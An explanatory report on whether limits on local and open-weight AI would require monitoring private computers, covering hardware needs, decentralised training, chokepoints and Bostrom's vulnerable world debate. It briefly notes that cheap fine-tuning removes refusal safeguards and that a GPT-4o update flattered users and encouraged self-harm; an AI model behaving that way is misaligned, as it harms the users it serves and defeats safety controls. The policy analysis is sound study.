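# Does Limiting Local and Open-Weight AI Require Surveillance of Private Computers?

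## What does it mean to limit local AI, and where can a limit be applied?

Local AI is AI that people run on hardware they control, such as a laptop, a gaming PC or an office server. With a service like ChatGPT, the model stays in a company's data centre and users send it requests over the internet. Local use of capable models depends largely on open-weight models, whose developers put the trained parameters online so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify them. A recent example is Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Dent (2026), in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*, described as a slimmed-down model light enough for one machine.

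Proposals to limit AI range from safety tests before release to an international pause on building more powerful models. Some critics argue that a limit on local models would work only if someone monitored private computers. Others reply that governments can act earlier, on chip makers, large data centres, developers or the websites that distribute models, and leave personal machines alone. "Banning" or "limiting" local AI can mean at least five different measures, though both camps tend to talk about it as one. An enforcer would need to see quite different things for each measure.

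### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in training, developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first round, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

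Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. It changes the model's weights and costs far less than pre-training. It can also remove safety features, because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time somebody asks it a question.

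Training a model takes far more computing than running it, and this difference matters a great deal for enforcement. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models released in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, or about 240 years on a single chip. Training the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took almost ten times less, or roughly 25 years on one chip. Yet once trained, gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters, runs on consumer devices with 16 GB of memory, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025).

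### Why a developer cannot recall or watch a published model

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can change it for everybody at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose release OpenAI could not reverse.

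A government order can have the same reach over a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that people keep on their own disks. It can take down the official copy and publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it.

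Publishing a model's weights also prevents the developer from monitoring deployments, detecting patterns of abuse or tracing a given misuse to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are and filter both their requests and the model's answers. A developer can ship the same filters with open weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for users to disable.

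### Five things a rule might forbid

The earliest stage a law can limit is the training of a new model. A pause on AI development usually does this by prohibiting developers from starting or finishing training runs above some size. Existing models remain on servers and laptops.

A law could instead leave training unrestricted and forbid developers from publishing the weights. They could still sell access through their own servers. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues for this approach on the grounds that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless dangerous models that fail them stay unpublished. The article also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. His objection is strong for weights that are already published, or that a foreign developer publishes beyond the reach of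 US law. It is weaker for a developer who obeys the ban, because the weights are then never released for others to copy.

Hosting a model or selling access to it is a separate act, and other companies often do it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes managed inference providers, which run a model on their own infrastructure so that customers don't have to. A government could ban these companies from offering a particular model, and ban websites from distributing the file, without making it an offence to keep a copy at home.

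A ban on possession would apply to the file itself, whether or not anyone ran it. A bill by US senator Josh Hawley comes close to this. According to Just Security, it would ban the import of all AI models from China, including open ones, so it would cover a person who downloads one. Importing is still a different offence from possessing, so the bill would not cover someone who downloaded the weights before it took effect or got them from a neighbour.

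Finally, a law may allow a model and copies of it but forbid certain uses, such as writing malware, or certain users. In July 2026, during a dispute over Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic referred to reports that US officials might bar American companies from using them. It opposed such a ban but supported chip controls and mandatory safety tests before release. One can therefore favour strict limits at one stage of a model's development or use and oppose them at another.

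### From the chip factory to a private computer

The gpt-oss models passed through every stage at which one of these rules could apply, and the number of people involved varies greatly from stage to stage.

A limit can be applied first to the sale of chips. Very few companies supply the chips that matter for large-scale training. The research group Epoch AI tracks ownership of chips from five of them: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. The buyers are concentrated too. Between 2024 and 2026, Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to disclosures that Epoch AI collected. An enforcer could look at orders, shipments and export papers, which are ordinary business records. These records show who received the hardware, but little about how the buyer later used it.

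The next place to apply a limit is the cluster, a large group of chips that work together in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed, and warns that real performance depends on the task. The companies that use clusters often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the computing power they use. A government could therefore question the cloud companies that supply many developers with hardware.

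Outsiders can learn a fair amount about clusters even without legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines companies' statements about electrical power with financial filings, analysts' figures and Epoch's own study of data centres. It estimates OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other business. These methods show that a cluster exists and roughly how big it is. An enforcer would need information from the operator to learn whether the cluster is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

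Many more organisations are involved at release. By September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of notable open models, listed 817 models from 270 organisations. An enforcer can easily see a release, since publication only works if people can find it, but reaching the publisher is harder when it is in another country. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places its critical boundary at the moment weights become public, because the developer may be unable to see or influence anything that happens to the model afterwards. The weights of a closed model could also leave a data centre through theft, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

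The files must then be hosted somewhere. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) presented the two models on 5 August 2025, and most people who want open weights look on that platform or a handful of similar ones. A platform has a record of which files it stores and how often they are downloaded. It can also delete a file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Determined people can still find a copy if someone has saved the file or uploaded it elsewhere.

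Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b alone. The number of users could be lower or higher, since one person or automated system may download the same file many times, and a single download can supply a whole company. An enforcer with access to a platform's logs could learn something about who downloaded the file directly, but the logs would not record copies passed from one person to another on a memory stick.

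The last stage is private use, and nobody has a reliable count of it. Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, as designed for consumer hardware. A person who runs such a model offline sends no request that a provider could log. An enforcer may still come across the results, such as a fake video or a wave of phishing emails, but tracing them back is difficult because a local user can remove the hidden marks that providers use to label AI-generated content.

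Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power that few people can run them at home, and many users will rent a server instead. The renter controls the software, but a cloud company owns the machine and knows who pays for it. Renting a server is therefore more like using a cluster than a laptop, even though the model's developer cannot see this use either.

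### Chokepoints, endpoints and leakage

A chokepoint is a stage with so few actors that a rule for them affects a great many users at once. Chip making, large clusters and the main hosting platforms are all chokepoints. The endpoint, at the other end of the path, is the user's own device. Leakage is any prohibited possession or use that a limit fails to stop.

Every rule will miss some cases, and how many misses are tolerable depends on the rule's aim. A few thousand hobbyists with old weights may hardly matter if a government wants to slow the development of the most powerful models, but a single copy may be too many if it wants to keep a dangerous capability out of everybody's hands. People who disagree about surveillance often have different aims in mind, so they disagree about how far down the path a rule has to go.

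Rules that do go as far as the endpoint can take three forms, with very different consequences for privacy:

- Under an **endpoint restriction**, a device blocks some operation and sends no word of it to anyone.
- Under **endpoint monitoring**, software or hardware on a device inspects what the owner stores or does.
- Under **endpoint reporting**, a device sends the result of such an inspection to a company or the state.

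A restriction does not have to involve reporting. Whether engineers can build a restriction that works without inspecting the owner's activity is a question of device design. The word "surveillance" describes reporting best and restriction alone least well.

The table lists the five prohibitions and the evidence an enforcer would look for under each. For each prohibition, the last column gives the question that determines whether the enforcer would need to look inside private computers.

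| What the rule forbids | Where evidence of a breach would lie | What the need for endpoint surveillance depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Chip sales, power use, cloud companies' records | Can a forbidden training run fit on hardware that people own privately? |
| Publishing the weights | The public internet | Does the rule have to deal with copies already in circulation? |
| Hosting the model or selling access | Public offers, customer accounts, payments | Does sharing among friends count as hosting? |
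| Possessing a copy | The owner's disk, and partly download logs | Can anyone prove possession without opening the disk? |
| Using the model for a given purpose | The user's device, and sometimes the results | Does the forbidden use leave traces outside the device? |

Real proposals may combine several rows. A law might forbid publishing a model's weights and also punish people who keep weights that were published anyway. Its demands on private computers would then come from the ban on possession, even if its sponsors saw it mainly as a rule for developers.

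## What can a personal computer run, and what can it train?

A government that bans the training of new models can ignore private computers only if those computers are too weak to do it. They are far too weak to train the largest models, but they can run capable finished ones. By August 2025, a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the world's best had been six to twelve months earlier. Much of the difference is that training requires more memory, more calculation and faster data exchange between chips.

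### How much memory a model needs

A computer runs a model quickly only if it can hold the weights in fast memory. In a gaming PC, this usually means the memory on the graphics card, or GPU, a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. The size of the weights depends on how many there are and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

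Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. A model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Muse Glimmer, takes up 60 GB at that size. At 4 bits it takes up 15 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which Epoch AI priced at under $2,500 in August 2025, has 32 GB of memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights need about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits, so just holding them would take 44 of those cards.

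The formula gives a minimum. The computer also has to store intermediate results for the text so far, which take more memory as the conversation gets longer. For a conversation of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Epoch AI added roughly 7 GB for these results and 2 GB for other software. On these assumptions, an RTX 5090 has room for about 40 billion parameters and the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, for about 27 billion. A 30-billion-parameter model therefore fits easily on the RTX 5090 but is slightly over the estimated limit for the RTX 4090.

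Reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer, need more memory. Epoch AI found that they could average 20,000 tokens per answer, which more than doubles the memory needed for intermediate results. An RTX 5090 could then hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

Owners can exceed these limits by moving some of the weights to the PC's ordinary memory, which slows the model down, or by pooling several computers over the internet. BigScience's *Petals* lets each volunteer load part of a model and join a network of people who serve the other parts. It runs the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at up to 6 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a chat, but 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost an hour.

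### Why abilities move to smaller machines

Quantization means rounding each of a model's weights to one of a small number of values. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the file by three quarters, while the model keeps most of its ability. Going much below 4 bits tends to reduce quality a lot.

Distillation makes a small model more capable without adding parameters, by training it on the outputs of a larger one. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published a model of the same size and family that it had trained on outputs from its much larger R1. This model scored 62% and needed the same amount of memory to run.

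Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, reduce computation by using only a few of their many groups of weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. The computer still needs to store all 30 billion, because the next token may use different groups. Sparse models therefore help most on machines with plenty of memory and a modest processor. Epoch AI points out that when memory is the limit, an ordinary "dense" model with the same total number of parameters tends to perform better.

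Prices reflect the same progress. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models fell by a factor of five to ten per year because of economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Someone who keeps the same computer benefits only from the more efficient algorithms.

### How far behind is a home computer?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. Epoch AI measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap grows to six months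 if the open model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of three months.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train them on, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

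Governments have run their own tests, especially of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By October 2026, the top open-weight model was its successor, GLM-5.3, which trailed by six to seven months in cyber, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

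The open models that lead such comparisons tend to be far too large for one gaming card, so these lags are a poor guide to what people can run at home. The best evidence on that is Epoch AI's study from August 2025. Epoch AI worked out the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's top consumer card at the time, found the strongest open models below that size, and compared their progress with that of the frontier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the lag on tests.

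In February 2026, Alibaba released a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on an RTX 5090 when compressed to 4 bits. The version that Alibaba hosts scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, which implies a lag of at least ten months. The comparison is loose, because the score's margin of error runs from 141 to 151 and a home user would have to run a compressed copy. Still, it suggests that the lag remained around a year or less at the start of 2026.

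### Why training at home is so much harder

Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer has to store several numbers for each parameter. These include the weight itself, a gradient that shows whether to raise or lower the weight, and running averages that keep the changes steady. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for running the model at 4 bits. The table applies these figures to four sizes of model and leaves out the memory needed for intermediate results.

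| Parameters | Running at 16 bits | Running at 4 bits | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| 30 billion (Muse Glimmer) | 60 GB | 15 GB | 480 GB |
| 72 billion | 144 GB | 36 GB | 1.15 TB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 45 TB |

A data-centre chip has far more memory than a gaming card. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB, and its newer B200 has about 180 GB. A server with eight B200s could barely hold the 72-billion-parameter model during training.

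Even with more memory, a personal computer would take too long to train a large model. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took the equivalent of about 240 years on a single H100. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about a hundred times as many as gpt-oss-120b. At the same efficiency, one H100 would need about 24,000 years, and a gaming card would need longer.

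Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging data so that they all work on the same version of the model. An H100 can send data to other chips in its server at about 450 GB a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the upload speed of a typical home connection at about 60 megabits (7.5 MB) a second, which is some 60,000 times slower.

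The article applies this to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. In the simplest method, every computer trains its own copy of the model and shares its corrections after each step. Sending and receiving a 32-bit correction for every parameter would take about eight days over a home connection. DeepSeek-V3 needed roughly 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

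Another approach is to split the model so that each computer holds only some of its layers. This solves the memory problem, but each machine has to wait for the previous one's results, and the internet delays add up. Home computers also differ in speed and go offline without warning. The researcher Ege Erdil says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that such problems make it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

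### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes decentralised projects from distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several data centres. Several AI laboratories already train this way, partly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could divide a 10-gigawatt run among data centres near 23 existing gas power plants. Each data centre would be a large industrial building, so dividing the run would not necessarily hide it.

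Decentralised projects instead use the ordinary internet to connect computers that belong to different people or companies. They save bandwidth mainly by exchanging data less often. In the DiLoCo method, each participant trains a separate copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the copies are combined, which cuts traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. Participants can also round their corrections to the model or send only the largest ones. But the loss in performance grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI extrapolates that a network of 10,000 would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to reach the same result.

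Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these techniques in *Covenant-72B* to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants did during the run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their corrections more than 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds. Their computers therefore spent about 94% of the time training, with upload speeds of no more than 110 megabits a second.

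The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) called it a standard model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 5 × 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

The internet connections were ordinary, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight B200 GPUs, which amounts to a data-centre server. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, was likewise trained by up to 14 participants with eight H100s each. Both projects show that small data centres can work together over the internet, but they are much weaker evidence of what home computers can do.

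Some other projects come closer to what individuals could do. Pluralis Research split a 7.5-billion-parameter model among volunteers, so no single machine had to hold all of it. Prime Intellect spread part of the training of INTELLECT-2 over more than 800 machines. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts is inference, so weaker machines can help with training without doing all the work the table describes.

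Another way to reduce traffic is to pass a whole model from one participant to the next. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came from a 70-day competition in the summer of 2026. Participants took the current best version, trained it further with their own data and hardware, and replaced it if theirs was clearly better. The final model has only 8.6 billion parameters but averages 62% on 11 benchmarks, against 58% for Covenant-72B. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, it takes up about 17 GB, which a typical home connection could upload in about 40 minutes.

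Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the computation used by the largest decentralised training projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralised projects would need another five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at frontier scale, but doubts that such projects will gather enough computing power this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but only a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

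### Changing a model that someone else has trained

Fine-tuning avoids most of these obstacles because someone else has already done the pretraining, which takes most of the computation. After pretraining Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues turned it into a chat assistant by training it on a further 14.8 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the original amount. Smaller changes need less training, and Petals advertises fine-tuning with a consumer graphics card.

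Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards also takes little compute, because the model already contains the relevant knowledge and only has to be trained not to refuse. Some models can be used dangerously without any modification. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't block help with developing cyberattacks. An enforcer should therefore assume that a published model's dangerous abilities are available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

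### Two different enforcement problems

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and very fast connections, all of which an enforcer can look for without searching private computers. Smaller runs are harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, so runs below a fixed treaty limit would produce increasingly capable models. Decentralised projects can also be harder to find, although open ones have to recruit participants and coordinate them online, which makes them visible.

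A person can run a model with 30 billion parameters on a single gaming graphics card, without an internet connection once the file is on the disk. Records of chip sales and electricity use will not distinguish that person from someone who plays games. A government that wants to stop this has to keep the weights from reaching the person, find evidence of their use outside the computer, or monitor or restrict the computer itself.

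## Why do critics expect limits on AI to end in the monitoring of private computers?

Critics of AI limits point out that offline use leaves little trace outside the computer, and they make two claims. The logical claim is that a limit on dangerous AI cannot work unless somebody inspects private computers. The political claim is that a government that builds the means to watch some chips will later use them to watch much more, even if the original limit never required it. Many critics make both claims, but the two claims need different evidence.

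### The logical argument

No single critic sets out the logical argument in full. Put together from several of them, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous abilities will come to run on ordinary hardware.
2. Nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.
3. Even a few remaining copies are too many.
4. Only the inspection of devices can find those copies.
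5. A serious limit on dangerous AI therefore requires the inspection of devices.

The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good. Models small enough to run on a home computer are around a year or less behind the most capable models, and developers cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded.

Supporters of regulation also accept much of the fourth premise. In *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, the writer Brian Chau quotes a paper that favours governing AI by controlling computing power. According to the paper, running a copy of a model takes so little hardware that an enforcer would struggle to detect which computers are doing it. The paper concludes that governments must regulate the development of models, because rules on their use would not be enough. Chau sees the same difficulty as a warning about how much surveillance a rule on software would need.

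The remaining premise is that even a few copies are too many. Some critics apply it to countries and companies. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to obey. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls pauses largely futile because no major power will hold back while its adversaries advance. If they are right, a pause may fail, but a country searching its own citizens' laptops would not help bring a foreign government into a treaty.

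Some people who want strict limits worry about individuals instead. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether a model that helps discover drugs should be open-source if it might also help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon. Even one copy of such a model could matter if someone who wanted to build a weapon obtained it.

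### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), examined what a society would have to do if almost anyone could cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

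Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could close physics departments, but some of the students it sent home would guess the reason. It could ban glass and seize batteries, but people would hide some. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are still destroyed, and the authorities punish possession of the materials severely, perhaps by execution on the spot. They enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids on homes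 and continuous digital monitoring.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

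- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The more harm each offender can do, the fewer offenders a society can tolerate. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, a state would have to prevent misuse with "virtually perfect reliability", because a single success would be catastrophic. He contrasts this with a much worse version of global warming, in which the harm comes from a great many small contributions, so the state can punish polluters afterwards and it doesn't matter if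 a few escape.

For the most dangerous cases he considers preventive policing, which means watching citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, since they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Running a local model offline would not hide it from such a system.

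Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what the system would have cost in 2019, but costs have since moved toward it. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that an AI model could examine one frame every ten seconds from all 100 million CCTV cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, or roughly $90 per American. This covers only the analysis of pictures from existing cameras. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI to fall tenfold each year.

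### What Bostrom recommends, and what his critics say

Bostrom leaves open whether to build the panopticon. He says that his argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He also lists dangers: despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, a majority could impose its views on everyone, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow alternatives.

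His practical suggestions are much narrower. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not every laboratory needs its own synthesis machine. He says restricting access to materials and equipment works well against some threats, but not when the ingredients are already widely available. Both sides of the AI debate can use this point, because data-centre chips are scarce enough to restrict, while the gaming cards that run smaller models are already in people's homes.

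He considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a society that waited until a black ball appeared might have only days to respond. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. He still thinks the risk might be worth taking, and that building the system carefully before a crisis could prevent a worse system from being built during one.

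The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to such scenarios. He also objected that anyone who looks for unnoticed benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for unnoticed harms. Bostrom says almost nothing about the harms in his paper because he thinks people already know about them, but Hanson argued that the long view might reveal new ones.

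*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that nobody can test the hypothesis until a black ball appears or the urn is empty. If even a small belief in it justified watching everyone on Earth, the essay argues, people would have to give up political liberty because of a guess. Bostrom's position is weaker than that, since he says the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. In a later exchange about the essay, its author agreed that Bostrom was arguing *pro tanto*. The objection still applies to anyone who thinks a remote chance of catastrophe is enough to justify total surveillance.

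Bostrom's paper also gives less support to a link between AI and the panopticon than its reputation suggests. His example of a dangerous AI race involves a few powerful developers, each of whom may launch an unsafe system for fear that a rival will do so first. He doubts that watching citizens would help much against dangers from states and other powerful actors, and thinks it might even make matters worse. His case for preventive policing would apply to AI if a model let ordinary individuals kill on a huge scale.

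### The 2023 dispute about data centres

In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected the claim that limits on computing power would create a global surveillance state. He argued that advanced chips are extremely hard to make and pass through several bottlenecks on different continents. Governments could track them with the kind of technology that locates smartphones, and the system could reveal information only when it detected too many chips in one place. Officials who suspected an illegal training run would have time to get a warrant, because training takes far longer than a few hours.

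A commenter writing as 1a3orn replied that this was far too optimistic. Mowshowitz had relied on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for detecting large training runs without exposing much else, but 1a3orn pointed out that the proposal itself described unsolved problems rather than a finished design. If developers learned to train over the internet, watching data centres would no longer be enough, and 1a3orn expected monitoring to become more invasive. 1a3orn also thought that even if engineers found a private way to do it, governments would be unlikely to choose the version that collected the least information.

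Later evidence supports 1a3orn only in part. Developers have trained models over the internet, but only at about 0.1% of frontier scale and with specialised AI chips, as Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) points out. A government worried about such training runs would first extend its monitoring to smaller owners of data-centre chips. It would have little reason to monitor gaming PCs until they could do a useful share of the training.

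The falling cost of training is a bigger problem for Mowshowitz's side. The campaign group PauseAI says tracking graphics chips is easier to enforce because training even a model the size of GPT-3 costs millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a $5 million training run would cost roughly $23,000 after three years, even if chips became no cheaper. Mowshowitz conceded that, perhaps decades later, governments might have to choose between restricting ordinary hardware and letting anyone train a dangerous system.

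Some supporters of a pause reply that governments could halt improvements in chips and training methods before that point. But Chau points out that limiting the methods means threatening to arrest people who publish research papers or code. Such a rule might avoid monitoring private computers but restrict free speech.

### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a former adviser to the US government on chip export controls, rejects the comparison that supporters of chip controls often make with controls on uranium. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check that a power station uses it only for electricity without monitoring the people who use that electricity. An AI chip has many legitimate uses, so inspectors looking for dangerous ones have to learn something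 about what its users are doing.

The author spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the excessively risky uses while preserving nearly everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The essay warns that whoever controlled the supply of computing power could establish permanent authoritarian rule, which might be worse than extinction. It still accepts some export controls and some requirements that sellers check their customers.

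This argument is about the supply of AI chips, so it does not by itself show that anyone must search a home. A crude limit on how many chips one buyer may own, for instance, would not require knowing what the chips compute. The difficulty arises when a rule permits a chip but forbids certain computations on it. Such a rule for home computers would be especially intrusive, because the same graphics card can run a game, a harmless chatbot or a forbidden model.

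### The fear that powers will grow

*AI doomers will doom us* makes both the logical and the political claim in their bluntest form. It argues that enforcement would require policing all computation, on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips, and ending encryption. It says the state would also have to monitor chip factories and look for unusual electricity use, and it predicts that the resulting agency would then find other technologies to protect humanity from. The argument about enforcement overstates what a ban on frontier training would require, because home computers are poorly suited to such training. The prediction about the agency does not depend on that argument and needs its own evidence.

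Patel expects governments to stretch phrases like "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" in an AI law, as the US government stretched the word "relevant" in the Patriot Act. That law, passed after the attacks of September 2001, allowed the government to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used it to justify collecting every phone record in the country, since some of them might prove relevant one day. Under an AI law, a government could call a model dangerous because it produced criticism of official policy or refused to help with surveillance.

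He also cites a dispute from early 2026, when the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress had created the power to make such declarations in order to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment.

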